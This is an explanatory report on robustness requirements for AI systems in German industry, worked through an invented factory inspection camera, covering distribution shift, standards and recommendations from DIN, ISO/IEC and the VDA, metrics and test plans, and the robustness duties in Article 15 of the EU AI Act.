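# Robustness requirements for deployed AI systems in German industry

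## How AI systems fail after installation, and who sets requirements in Germany

Robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep a stated level of performance under stated changes or disturbances, though standards, laws and research papers word the definition differently. Engineers have long worried that a device that works on the test bench may work less well in the plant, on the road or after two years of wear. AI systems have a similar problem because their behaviour comes from examples. To build a system that tells good welds from bad ones, engineers collect examples of both and use an algorithm to fit a rule to them, rather than writing the rule themselves. That rule may no longer hold when conditions differ from those in the examples.

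### Model, data and system

In an invented but ordinary example, a camera at the end of a production line sorts car parts into good and defective. The line makes 10,000 parts a day, of which 100 are defective. The VDA, Germany's car industry association, mentions this kind of end-of-line check as a use for AI in its guide for quality managers, *Artificial Intelligence in Quality Management* (2026).

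To build the sorter, engineers photograph several thousand parts, and inspectors label each photograph with the correct verdict. These verdicts, called ground truth, can also come from certified measuring equipment, and any mistake in them carries over into every later step. The engineers then split the photographs into training data, which is the larger share, and test data. An algorithm uses the training data to set the numbers inside the model, a mathematical function that takes in an image and returns a verdict. The engineers test the model on images that weren't used in training because a model can score perfectly on its training data by memorising it, and such a score wouldn't show how well the model judges new parts.

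The model is only one component of an AI system. In a system that inspects parts on a conveyor belt, the other components include the camera, the lamp above the belt, the software that crops and brightens each image, the threshold at which a part counts as defective, and the arm that pushes defective parts off the belt. If an inspector rechecks doubtful parts, that person is part of the system too. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act regulates systems, and regulates models themselves only if they are general-purpose, such as large language models, while most machine-learning research develops solutions for models.

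In a factory, the performance of an AI system can change independently of the performance of its model. An ageing lamp can make the system sort less accurately even though the model is unchanged, and a second check by a person can keep the system's performance steady while the model's gets worse. Testing the model on stored images covers neither case.

### What a test score covers

Suppose the test data contain 1,000 images of defective parts and the model flags 980 of them. Its detection rate is 98%, so on a normal day two of the 100 defective parts pass as good. The standard error of this estimate is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 1,000), or about 0.44 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 97.1% to 98.9%.

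Then the plant changes supplier, and the new parts have a different surface finish. Detection falls to 85%, and 15 defective parts pass each day, which is far outside the margin. The margin was calculated correctly, but it allowed only for random variation among parts like those in the test data, and the parts with the new finish are different.

Overall accuracy, the most common summary figure, barely reflects the damage. Leaving false alarms aside, the camera sorted 99.98% of all parts correctly before the change and 99.85% after it. A camera that passed every part would reach 99%. When defects are rare, overall accuracy is almost useless as a warning, so engineers have to track the detection rate separately.

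A little notation makes clear what a test score depends on. Write x for the image of a part and y for the correct verdict. The joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability that a particular image and a particular verdict occur together, splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

Here P(x) is the probability of the image, and P(y|x) is the probability of each verdict once the image is known. If f(x) is the model's verdict, its error rate is

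error rate = Σ P(x) · P(y ≠ f(x) | x)

where the sum runs over all possible images. Each image counts in proportion to how often it turns up, multiplied by the probability that the correct verdict differs from the model's. After installation f stays the same unless someone retrains the model. The other two terms belong to the factory. A test estimates the sum for the P(x) and P(y|x) that held when the engineers collected their images, and if either changes, the estimate describes a factory that no longer exists.

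### Three ways for the data to change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was developed on and the data it receives in use. Its several forms need different remedies.

In an input shift, such as the new surface finish, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. A deep scratch is still a defect, and inspectors apply the same criteria as before. But the day's production now yields images of a kind that was rare in the training data, and the model can perform poorly on them. Nolte and colleagues give the medical example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine, which changes how the images look. The usual remedy is to train the model on more images of the new kind.

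A shift in the frequency of outcomes is easier to express by splitting the joint distribution the other way, as P(y)P(x|y). P(y) changes, but P(x|y) stays the same because good and defective parts each look as they did before. Suppose a cutting tool wears down and the share of defective parts rises from 1% to 3%, or from 100 to 300 a day. The camera still detects 98% of them, so it misses six a day instead of two, and the customer receives three times as many defective parts even though the model has not become any worse at detecting them.

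The changed defect rate also affects how likely an ambiguous image is to show a defective part. Suppose a faint grey line appears on half of all defective parts and on 0.5% of good ones. By Bayes' rule, a part with this line has about a 50% chance of being defective when 1% of all parts are defective, and about a 76% chance when 3% are. A threshold chosen for the old defect rate now lets too many doubtful parts through, but the plant can often fix this by moving the threshold, without retraining the system.

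Concept drift is a change in the relation between the input and the correct output, in other words in P(y|x) itself. Imagine that a customer tightens the specification, and hairline scratches that used to be acceptable now count as defects. If 40 parts a day have such scratches, the number of defective parts rises from 100 to 140. The model still finds the same 98 and passes the other 42, which is a detection rate of 70%. The images are exactly what they were last week. (A changed defect rate also moves P(y|x) for ambiguous images, as the grey line shows, so it is clearer to keep the term concept drift for cases in which the same image has come to mean something else.)

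Rerunning the original test would not help in any of these cases. The stored images still have the old finish and the old verdicts, so the model would score 98% as before. A sample of current parts with current verdicts would help, but inspectors would have to spend time producing it. Software could detect the new finish from the images alone, but not the stricter specification, because that doesn't change anything the camera records.

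Practitioners distinguish fewer kinds of shift. The VDA calls change over time drift and divides it into data drift, which is a change in the input data, and concept drift. It has no separate term for a change in the defect rate. Its checklist of causes covers new material batches and suppliers, machine updates, seasonal effects, changes of shift, ageing or badly calibrated sensors, and changes to the way software prepares the data. One cause can produce several kinds of shift at once. For example, a worn tool makes defects more frequent and may also leave a kind of burr that is not in the training data.

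Some distribution shifts are present from the first day. If most of the training images come from one production line, the model may detect faults less well on the others. The VDA treats this case as bias, but the mechanism is the same as in other distribution shifts. An AI system can also cause a shift itself. When a model predicts machine failures and mechanics replace parts in response, fewer failures occur, and the new data no longer resemble the training data.

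### Who does what in Germany

No single German body decides how many defective parts the camera may miss. Several have a hand in the rules and the testing:

- DIN, the German Institute for Standardization, and DKE, which covers electrical and information technology, organise the committees in which experts write standards.
- The VDA represents carmakers and their suppliers and publishes recommendations on quality management for them.
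- The BSI, the Federal Office for Information Security, is the government's IT security office.
- The TÜV companies, a group of separate firms with a common name, and their competitor DEKRA test and certify products and plants for paying clients.
- The Fraunhofer institutes do applied research, much of it with or for industry.
- The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy networks, is now also the main market surveillance authority for AI, which means that it checks whether systems on the market comply with the law.

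More than 570 experts contributed to DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a plan for which AI standards the country should work towards. An expert group of 24 supported the roadmap's coordinators and included people from the VDA, the BSI, the TÜV companies' association, DEKRA, the Fraunhofer institute IAIS and the Bundesnetzagentur. Working together probably helps these organisations keep their terminology consistent. It also means that testing firms, which stand to earn money from certification, took part in a process whose first recommendation was a certification programme for trustworthy AI.

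A German law implementing the AI Act came into force on 29 July 2026 and made the Bundesnetzagentur the market surveillance authority, the single point of contact and the office for complaints (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The agency also coordinates the other authorities and is setting up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which smaller firms in particular can develop and test AI systems.

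The Bundesnetzagentur supervises AI systems by default, but most of § 2 of the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) sets out exceptions. Authorities that already enforce certain EU product rules, such as those for cableways, also supervise AI connected with those products. The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI in the regulated business of banks and insurers. The authorities under the EU's Machinery Regulation supervise AI built into machines, and they can ask a competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur for expert help. Many equipment makers will therefore deal with an authority they already know.

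Under the same law, the BSI authorises the outside bodies that may assess high-risk biometric systems, such as certain kinds of face recognition, until Germany designates its surveillance authority under a separate EU law on the cybersecurity of digital products. The national accreditation body, DAkkS, evaluates and monitors those outside bodies. In its press release *KI-MIG*, the TÜV companies' association (TÜV-Verband) welcomed the concentration of surveillance at the Bundesnetzagentur and called for capable authorities to be built up quickly.

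### Law, standards, recommendations and company rules

A requirement for the parts camera could come from any of four kinds of rule, and they differ in whom they bind.

Law binds everyone within its scope, and authorities can impose fines for breaches. The main example is the AI Act, an EU regulation that lawmakers amended in 2026. It already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Act sets general requirements but no detection rates. It requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of robustness but does not define what is appropriate for a given machine.

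Harmonised standards are meant to supply that detail. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write them, expert committees draft them, and the Commission cites the finished standards in the EU's Official Journal. A firm that follows a cited standard enjoys a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start from the assumption that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a firm that shows compliance in another way has to make the whole argument itself. Nolte and colleagues see the presumption as the incentive to adopt the standard.

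The Commission originally wanted the AI standards, including specifications for robustness, by 30 April 2025. It did not announce the citation of EN 18286:2026 until 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. That standard covers quality management for high-risk systems, meaning how a provider organises its work, and does not provide a test method for cameras.

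Voluntary specifications carry no presumption of conformity. They include many international standards that the Official Journal does not cite, and the VDA's guide, which the association labels a "non-binding VDA recommendation". Such documents can still become binding in practice, for example when a carmaker writes one into a purchasing contract and a supplier has to comply to get the order.

Recommendations often describe the law as well, so it helps to check which kind of document one is reading. The VDA states that even AI systems in lower risk classes must meet certain requirements of the AI Act, and gives robustness as an example. Nolte and colleagues, however, interpret the Act's robustness requirement as applying only to high-risk systems. The VDA warns that its guide does not replace a legal assessment, and quality managers would do well to take that warning seriously on this point.

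Company rules are the most specific. The plant in the example might require the camera to find at least 97% of defective parts in a weekly sample, and require inspectors to take over the sorting whenever it finds fewer. This may well be the only rule for such a camera that contains a number. It binds employees as an instruction from their employer, but it binds the camera's manufacturer only if the contract includes it.

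## What robustness means and how it becomes a testable requirement

The plant in the example has set its own rule that the camera must find at least 97% of defective parts in a weekly sample. This check detects a problem only after it has begun. A buyer who orders a robust camera wants some assurance in advance that it will still find defects in the winter, when the lamp has aged and the metal comes from another mill. Before the maker can give that assurance, both sides have to agree on what "robust" covers.

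### Three definitions in use in Germany

ISO and IEC, the international bodies that jointly publish many AI standards, have the widest definition. In *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, ISO/IEC (2021) called an AI system robust if it can maintain its "level of performance under any circumstances". Their vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, has essentially the same wording. The European standards body CEN adopted the vocabulary unchanged in June 2023, and national standards bodies, including Germany's DIN, had until December of that year to make it a national standard (ISO/IEC, 2023, European foreword).

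No machine can meet this definition literally, since a camera with its lens covered detects nothing. A note in the 2021 report counts hardware failures, such as a broken lamp, among the circumstances the definition covers. The word "performance" is also ambiguous. The vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC (2022), defines it as a "measurable result", which might be the number of parts sorted per minute. ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, uses "functional correctness" instead because software engineers usually take "performance" to mean speed, according to the explanation reproduced on the software architecture site arc42.

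DIN SPEC 92001-2, published in December 2020, divides robustness by the source of the disturbance. (A DIN SPEC is a specification that a group of organisations can write much faster than a full standard.) The specification distinguishes adversarial robustness, which concerns disturbances computed to make an AI module fail, from corruption robustness, which concerns natural disturbances such as signal noise or poor data quality (summary in DIN's *Robust AI*). The table of contents in DIN (2020) places distribution shift under corruption robustness.

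The VDA guide of March 2026 cites ISO/IEC 22989 for its definition but rewords it to say that a robust system delivers "stable and reliable outputs" despite changing conditions, disruptions or outliers. Dropping "any circumstances" makes the definition more realistic, but stable outputs are not the same as maintained performance. If a customer tightens the specification so that a hairline scratch counts as a defect, an inspection camera that still passes scratched parts has stable outputs but makes mistakes.

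The VDA then narrows the term to the model's resistance to noisy data, fluctuating surroundings and new variants. Its older volume, *Robust Production Process*, applies robustness to the whole operation. A robust process runs to plan, copes with disruptions, and delivers the right quantity on time and to specification. The VDA says a robust AI system "supports but does not replace" this process robustness. A plant can have either kind without the other. If detection stays at 98% through every change of lamp and metal but the conveyor jams twice a week, only the model is robust. The process can also be fairly robust with a fragile model, for example when detection falls to 85% on new metal but inspectors take over within the hour.

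The choice of definition can determine who pays. If the lamp fails, the AI system has failed to maintain its performance under the ISO/IEC definition, and the camera's maker may be held responsible. Under the VDA's narrower definition, the model received an image that nobody could have judged, and the lamp is a maintenance issue. A contract that requires only "robust AI" can be read either way.

### Accuracy, reliability and deliberate attack

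A robustness test uses accuracy under normal conditions as its baseline. A draft of Part 3 in the same series, ISO/IEC (2025), treats performance as how well a system works in typical conditions and robustness as how that performance changes in extreme or unexpected ones. Two cameras that both detect 98% of defects in the laboratory can therefore differ greatly in robustness. A camera that finds 80% of defects in any lighting is more robust than one that drops from 99% to 90% when the lighting changes, although the second is preferable because it finds more defects even at its worst.

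Reliability is harder to separate from robustness because the documents relate the two differently. ISO/IEC 22989 defines them separately, while ISO/IEC 25059 treats robustness as part of reliability. DIN's newer document on AI risks, DIN (2024), also includes robustness in its chapter on reliability, along with standard cases, error interception and uncertainty. A proposal for a reliability standard from BIS, India's standards body, quotes the ISO/IEC definition of reliability, "consistent intended behaviour and results", and would measure it as failure-free operation for a stated time under stated conditions. The parts camera is unreliable if it gives different verdicts on the same part under the same conditions, and it lacks robustness if its verdicts go wrong once the metal changes.

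Resistance to attack means robustness against an opponent who searches for weak points. Suppose one in a million patterns of dust on the lens makes the model pass a scratched part. Dust will almost never settle in that pattern, but an attacker with a copy of the model can search for it. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) gives an example of each kind of disturbance. In a field study in Thailand, a model that had matched certified ophthalmologists in grading eye disease could not grade many of the images because clinics had taken them in poor light. In an attack on self-driving cars, researchers placed a coloured patch in the scene, which disabled the system that estimates motion.

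The two kinds also differ in theory. In the standard mathematical model of an attack, the opponent may replace an input with any point in an allowed set around it. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) shows that learning becomes easier when the opponent's choice is partly random. Most factory disturbances are closer to the random case. For example, an oil film on the lens is a more likely cause of missed defects than a supplier altering parts to get them past the camera.

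### Three ways to measure it

Write t for a disturbance, such as a dim lamp, and t(x) for the image of part x under that disturbance. Let R(t) be the detection rate under t, the probability that the model flags a part given that the part is defective. If q(t) is the share of defective parts that arrive under disturbance t, then

average performance = Σ q(t) · R(t)

This figure estimates how many defects the camera will miss in the long run. It can hide a disturbance that is rare and disastrous, which the next measure picks out:

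worst-condition performance = min R(t), over all t in the allowed set T

A stricter version counts a defective part as detected only if the model flags it under every disturbance in T. Research on attacks uses this loss because an attacker may choose a different disturbance for each part.

Local stability concerns a single image. It is the distance from that image to the nearest one that receives a different verdict:

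r(x) = min d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here d is a measure of distance that the engineers have to choose, for example the summed difference in pixel brightness.

The table compares two invented models for the parts camera under normal conditions and two disturbances. Its last row refers to one photograph of a scratched part.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions (80% of parts) | 99% | 97% |
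| Dim lamp (15%) | 97% | 96% |
| Smeared lens (5%) | 80% | 93% |
| Average performance | 97.75% | 96.65% |
| Worst-condition performance | 80% | 93% |
| Distance to the nearest changed verdict | 5 units | 2 units |

A is better on average and B in the worst condition. With 100 defective parts a day, A misses about 225 defects in 100 days and B about 335. But on a day when the lens is smeared, A misses 20 and B only seven. If each missed part costs the customer a fixed sum, A is the better purchase. If the customer stops accepting deliveries after one bad day, B is. (On the strict version B still wins. It scores between 86% and 93%, depending on how far the parts it misses under each condition are the same ones, and A scores between 76% and 80%.)

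Local stability misleadingly favours A in this example. Suppose the two units that change B's verdict form an intricate pattern of pixels that no lamp or lens would produce, while the five units that change A's verdict are ordinary blur. A smeared lens that adds six units of blur would change A's verdict, even though A has the larger safety distance. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) argues more generally that the nearest image with a different verdict is not a sufficient measure of real-world robustness. The formula does not account for how likely each disturbance is.

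Stability also does not guarantee that the verdict is correct. A camera that passes every part is perfectly stable, because no disturbance changes its verdict, but it finds no defects. It would still pass one of the tests in the ISO/IEC draft, in which engineers measure performance in expected and unexpected conditions and count the system as robust if the drop between them is below a threshold. The camera's detection rate is zero in both conditions, so there is no drop. A requirement should therefore set a minimum level of performance as well as, or instead of, a maximum drop.

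*Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues that accuracy-type scores lack a theoretical justification as measures of robustness, and proposes a measure based on a theory of model validation called posterior agreement. This criticism may matter to someone choosing between models for conditions that nobody can yet sample, but less to a plant that has to account to its customer for missed defects, because both parties care about the detection rate itself.

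### Robustness of what, to what and where

All these formulas leave the disturbances in T, their frequencies and the measure of performance unspecified. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that any general definition does the same. They begin with an idea most people would accept, that a model is robust when small changes in input cause small changes in output. To apply it, an engineer has to know which changes count, how small they are, which output must hold steady and how steady it must be. The answers depend on what the system is for, so in their view robustness is not a fixed property of a system. A claim of robustness has to state what must remain stable, which disturbances the system must withstand and the environment it operates in.

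What must remain stable depends on the system's purpose. A filter that selects harmless videos for children should let very few harmful ones through, even if it also blocks some good ones. A system that looks for shoplifters may raise some false alarms if it misses few thieves. A drop in the same measure could therefore be serious for one system and trivial for the other. Freiesleben and Grote, whose analysis Tamponi and colleagues build on, also include a tolerance, the amount by which performance may change. They would allow much less change for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

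Tamponi and colleagues illustrate how much depends on context by comparing two published studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one study, researchers subjected a kidney cancer model to six kinds of adversarial attack. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both groups compared the same performance score before and after the disturbance, but a good result in one test would have been no evidence about the other. The paper contains no experiment of its own, and two cases cannot show how often this happens, but the logical point does not depend on an experiment.

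The proposed remedy is more open to dispute. Tamponi and colleagues want domain-specific standards beneath the general ones, and a repository of good practice that the European standards organisations would maintain. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre prefers a few general requirements, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. A firm that sells the same camera to carmakers and food producers might well agree with the Centre. Tamponi and colleagues answer that the Centre also wants the general requirements to be clear enough for specific uses, and they doubt that one text can be both general and that clear.

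The ISO/IEC draft of 8 December 2025 requires an organisation to document the intended domain of use and the kind of robustness it is assessing, and to set and justify thresholds before the assessment. The draft does not specify threshold values, so two makers of similar cameras could choose different ones and both comply. Article 15 of the AI Act, the source of the legal robustness requirement, does not specify values either.

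### A worn lens, a new batch and an unknown defect

Three troubles from the factory show how far the scheme of *Lost in Vagueness* helps.

The worn lens is the easy case. The detection rate for known defects must remain stable, the disturbance is a gradual loss of contrast, and the environment is one station with one type of lamp. An engineer can measure contrast by photographing a printed test pattern, simulate wear by blurring stored images, and check the simulation with a worn lens. The requirement can set a limit, such as 70% of a new lens's contrast. The system lacks robustness if the detection rate drops sharply while contrast is above that limit, but if the drop occurs only below it, the plant should already have replaced the lens.

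A new material batch is harder to specify because nobody can list future batches. The engineers need a measurable property to represent them, such as surface roughness. They might require the camera to cope with any metal whose roughness is between 0.8 and 1.6 micrometres. But a batch can fall within that range and still look different, perhaps because the mill used another rolling oil that leaves a faint tint. The maker would say that the specification didn't cover the tint, while the buyer would say that the metal was within the specified range. A written requirement doesn't prevent this argument, but it narrows it to whether roughness was the right property to specify.

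Suppose a coating process starts to produce blisters, which do not appear in any training image, and the camera passes the blistered parts as good. The maker can argue that blisters fall outside the specification. The camera was built to find scratches, dents, burrs and missing holes, it still finds them, and no one can test for defects they have not imagined. The buyer can argue that the camera's purpose was to stop defective parts, and that a blister is a defect. The documents do not settle this. The VDA includes new variants among the things a robust model should resist. The ISO/IEC draft distinguishes robustness within the intended domain, which includes rare events, from robustness outside it. Its example is a speech recogniser designed for German as spoken in Germany, a domain that includes technical terms borrowed from English, though they are rare, but excludes Austrian German. Testing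 the recogniser on Austrian speakers can still inform users without implying that the maker designed it for those speakers.

Whether blisters fall within the camera's domain depends on how the parties wrote down its task. If the task is to find four named defects, blisters are outside the domain, which protects the maker but leaves the customer with blistered parts. If the task is to find every part that departs from the drawing, blisters are inside the domain, and the maker has promised something it cannot fully test.

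A better solution is for the contract to exclude recognising new defects but require the camera to notice when a part looks unfamiliar and send it to an inspector. The ISO/IEC draft allows for robustness of this kind, in which the system detects a disturbance and hands control to an operator. Engineers can test it, at least roughly, by removing all images of one known defect, say burrs, from the training data and counting how many burred parts the camera then sends to an inspector. The result doesn't guarantee that the camera will flag blistered parts, which may look more like good parts than burred ones do.

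### The risk process in DIN SPEC 92001-2

DIN SPEC 92001-2, which is available free of charge, offers a procedure for deciding which disturbances need a requirement. Stephan Hinze, managing director of neurocat, initiated the specification, and the group that wrote it over 18 months included Bosch, Microsoft's German subsidiary, TÜV Süd Auto Service, the research centre DFKI and several universities. The procedure has five steps, carried out once for attacks and once for natural disturbances. In the parts plant, the steps for natural disturbances would go roughly as follows.

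1. In the step called scope, context and criteria, the organisation works out general requirements for its own AI risks. The plant records what the camera is for, where it stands, and how many missed defects the customer will accept.
2. Threat model analysis identifies what could go wrong. Here the plant lists the ageing lamp, the smeared lens, new metal, and parts that arrive at an angle. In the half on attacks, the corresponding list would cover who might want to fool the camera and what access they have.
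3. Impact analysis, which the table of contents calls likelihood and impact analysis, weighs the listed threats. Suppose a smeared lens lowers detection from 98% to 90% on 12 days a year. That is eight extra missed defects a day, or 96 a year. If new metal lowers it to 85% and the plant needs five days to notice, that is 13 a day, or 65. The smeared lens causes more misses in total, but the misses from new metal come in a single week, which may upset the customer more.
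4. Robustness evaluation measures what the system does under the chosen disturbances. Depending on the use, developers can work in digital, simulated or physical surroundings. For the lens, that could mean blurring stored images, rendering artificial ones, or fitting a worn lens to the camera.
5. Treatment, which DIN calls mitigation, reduces the risks that the evaluation has confirmed, by strengthening the model or defending it against attacks. The plant might train the model on blurred images. It might also find that wiping the lens every morning is cheaper.

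DIN's summary describes the steps in sequence. The 2021 ISO/IEC report describes a similar workflow but includes an explicit loop. If the system misses its targets, the team returns to whichever earlier step was deficient. Without such a loop, the plant could train on blurred images and never find out whether that helped.

The specification contains 53 technical requirements, sorted into priority categories. DIN also suggests that developers and operators divide their AI modules into risk categories and match robustness to the risk, so a camera that sorts brackets would need less effort than one that steers a forklift. An older Deutsche Telekom white paper used a similar idea. It separated the assessment of how robust a model needs to be, based on the effects and probability of wrong decisions, from the assessment of how robust it is.

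The 53 requirements serve mainly to organise the work. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes the DIN SPEC series as aimed at companies in all sectors. Such a series can hardly specify limits for one plant, such as how dim the lamp above a conveyor belt may become, so the plant has to add its own figures.

### A requirement for the parts camera

The following invented requirement contains what a tester would need. Its operating conditions are the written range of conditions in which the camera must work. Vehicle engineers call the equivalent range an operational design domain.

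| Element | Text of the requirement |
|---|---|
| Task | Sort brackets from line 2 into good and defective. Defective means scratched, dented, burred or missing a hole, beyond the limits on the customer's drawing. |
| Operating conditions | Light at the part: 800 to 1,200 lux. Belt speed: 0.2 to 0.5 metres per second. Surface roughness: 0.8 to 1.6 micrometres. Lens contrast: at least 70% of a new lens. Rotation of the part: up to 15 degrees. |
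| Disturbances | Any change within these ranges, singly or in combination. IT security rules cover deliberate manipulation. |
| Metrics | Share of defective parts detected, and share of good parts rejected. |
| Threshold for acceptance | In every test run, the camera misses at most 12 of 200 defective parts and rejects at most 20 of 1,000 good ones. |
| Threshold in operation | The camera detects at least 97% of defective parts in the weekly sample. |
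| Unfamiliar parts | When engineers withhold one defect type from training, the camera sends at least 160 of 200 parts with that defect to an inspector. |
| Fallback | If a condition leaves its range or the weekly figure falls below 97%, the arm diverts all parts to inspectors. The plant holds and rechecks everything sorted since the last passed check. |

The limit of 12 misses in 200 comes from the contract with the customer, who in this example accepts up to ten defective parts a day. With 100 defects a day, the camera has to find at least 90% of them even under difficult conditions. The test requires 94% so that a camera with a true rate of only 90% is unlikely to pass by luck. Such a camera would pass a single run about 3% of the time, while one at 95% would pass about four times in five and one at 98% almost always. The 95% camera is good enough for the customer, but over many runs it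 would probably fail at least one. The maker can ask for larger samples to reduce that risk, but they cost more.

The limit on rejected good parts prevents a camera from meeting the detection threshold by rejecting everything. The team should also set all the figures before testing starts, as the ISO/IEC draft requires for its thresholds. Otherwise, they will be strongly tempted to choose whatever threshold the system has just met.

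The fallback needs as much checking as the model. The plant can use a light meter to check that the lighting is within range, a speed sensor for the belt, a daily photograph of the test pattern for the lens and the supplier's certificate for the metal. Software can measure rotation from the image. The plant also needs enough inspectors. At five seconds a part, 10,000 parts take almost 14 hours to inspect, so it needs about two people it can call at short notice, or it has to slow the line.

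### 1,024 combinations and 16 tests

The requirement covers any combination of conditions within the ranges, and nobody can test them all. If the engineers choose four levels for each of the five conditions, from 1 (easiest) to 4 (hardest), there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. With 200 defective parts in each run, testing every combination would take 204,800 photographs of defective parts alone.

Many software faults need only one or two conditions to appear, so testers have a well-known shortcut called pairwise testing, which includes every pair of levels at least once, for example the dimmest light with the fastest belt. There are ten ways to choose two of the five conditions and 16 pairs of levels for each, which makes 160 pairs. Each run covers ten of them, so at least 16 runs are needed, and 16 are enough only if no pair occurs twice. The plan below covers all 160 pairs in 16 runs. Each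 cell is one run and gives the levels of roughness, lens wear and rotation, in that order.

| | Belt speed 1 | Belt speed 2 | Belt speed 3 | Belt speed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Light 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 3 | 4, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Light 3 | 3, 4, 2 | 4, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Light 4 | 4, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 4 | 2, 4, 1 | 1, 3, 2 |

The plan needs 3,200 photographs of defective parts. Each level of roughness occurs in four runs, so the engineers can collect 200 defective parts at each level and photograph every part four times, once in each run. At 100 defects a day, 800 parts would take eight days to collect, but finding metal with all four levels of roughness takes longer.

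The plan is much less likely to catch failures that need three conditions at once. The 16 runs include only 160 of the 640 combinations of three levels. Suppose scratches become invisible only when the light is dimmest, the surface roughest and the lens most worn. The only run with the dimmest light and the roughest surface has lens wear at level 2, so the camera could pass all 16 runs despite this weakness.

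The plan can also miss failures between the chosen levels. For example, a flickering lamp might leave dark stripes across the image only at a belt speed between two tested ones. The plan also omits conditions that nobody listed, such as vibration from a neighbouring press. The average over the 16 runs does not predict the detection rate in daily operation, because the plan gives the dimmest light as much weight as the brightest, while on most days the lamp is probably fine. To predict that rate, the engineers would have to weight the results by the frequencies q(t).

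When a run fails, the engineers also can't tell which condition caused the failure, because all five have usually changed at once. The ISO/IEC draft calls for testing each disturbance separately wherever possible, and then in meaningful combinations. Changing one condition at a time also takes 16 runs, one with every condition at level 1 and three more for each of the five conditions. The two plans share only the run with everything at level 1, so together they need 31 runs. Neither plan includes the run with all five conditions at their hardest level, which the engineers would be wise to add as the thirty-second.

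## Where the law requires robustness

The plant could have set a laxer requirement for its parts camera, but Article 15 of the AI Act obliges makers of some AI systems to make them robust whether or not a customer asks for it. In its impact assessment, which Nolte and colleagues quote, the European Commission concedes that a firm "would anyway have to ensure that their product actually works", but defends the duty as a way to make substandard firms improve.

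The duty applies only to high-risk systems, so a firm first has to find out whether it has one.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

The Act classes some AI systems as high-risk based on EU product law. Annex I lists the relevant laws, which cover products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets two conditions. It must be one of these products or a safety component of one, and the product law must require an outside body to assess the product.

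The other route depends on what the system is for. Annex III lists sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. A provider whose system falls under one of these headings can argue that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow clerical task. The provider then has to document that assessment and register the system. This exception does not cover systems that profile people.

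In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the EU's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure endangers them. The provider determines the intended purpose, so without the failure criterion it could avoid the classification by describing its product differently.

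A new paragraph excludes AI that firms use solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, convenience, performance optimisation and a few similar functions. The next paragraph overrides this exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Many factory applications will be excluded, but not simply because they are labelled "quality control".

### What Article 15 demands

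Under paragraph 1, a high-risk system must be accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks to an "appropriate" degree, and its performance on all three counts must stay consistent over its whole life cycle. Paragraph 4 covers robustness in more detail and in stricter wording, requiring these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise inside the system or in its surroundings, particularly when it interacts with people or other systems.

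Taken literally, that demand has no limit, since a machine with two safety cameras could always have a third. Nolte and colleagues interpret paragraph 4 as the definition of "appropriate" for robustness, but they use other articles to limit it. Providers must consider the system's purpose and the state of the art under Article 8, and Article 9 allows for some remaining risk and for the need to balance requirements against one another. This limited reading is more plausible, since under the literal one, any product that a richer maker could improve would fall short. The required level can still rise over time. If better methods for handling dim images become standard practice, robustness that was appropriate in 2028 may be too low in 2033.

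Providers may use technical measures and organisational ones, such as a rule that somebody cleans the camera lens every morning. They may also use redundancy, such as a light barrier that stops the machine when the camera fails.

Paragraph 4 also covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. For example, recruitment software might retrain itself every month on how well recent recruits have done, and learn to reject applicants with a two-year gap in their CV. Since the firm then hires none of them, the software never receives the data that could show the rule to be wrong. The Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risk of biased outputs in such loops, but only for systems that go on learning after sale. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers of frozen models may also have to address feedback, under paragraph 1, because it can make the model less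 accurate.

Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity and requires resilience against unauthorised people who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It mentions poisoned training data, manipulated models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws", a term with no settled meaning in machine learning. Some of its duties concern only AI-specific vulnerabilities, which the Act doesn't define either. Nolte and colleagues suggest treating a vulnerability as AI-specific if it would disappear when the model was replaced with rules written by hand. By this test, a printed pattern that makes a safety camera overlook a worker exploits an AI-specific vulnerability, while a default password on the camera is an ordinary one.

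Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidental errors and faults but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the first duty, robustness, is slightly stricter, and suggest that this is because providers mostly control errors and faults. That explanation fits factories poorly, because the maker of a camera doesn't control the customer's lamps or the steel mill.

### Four problems with the wording

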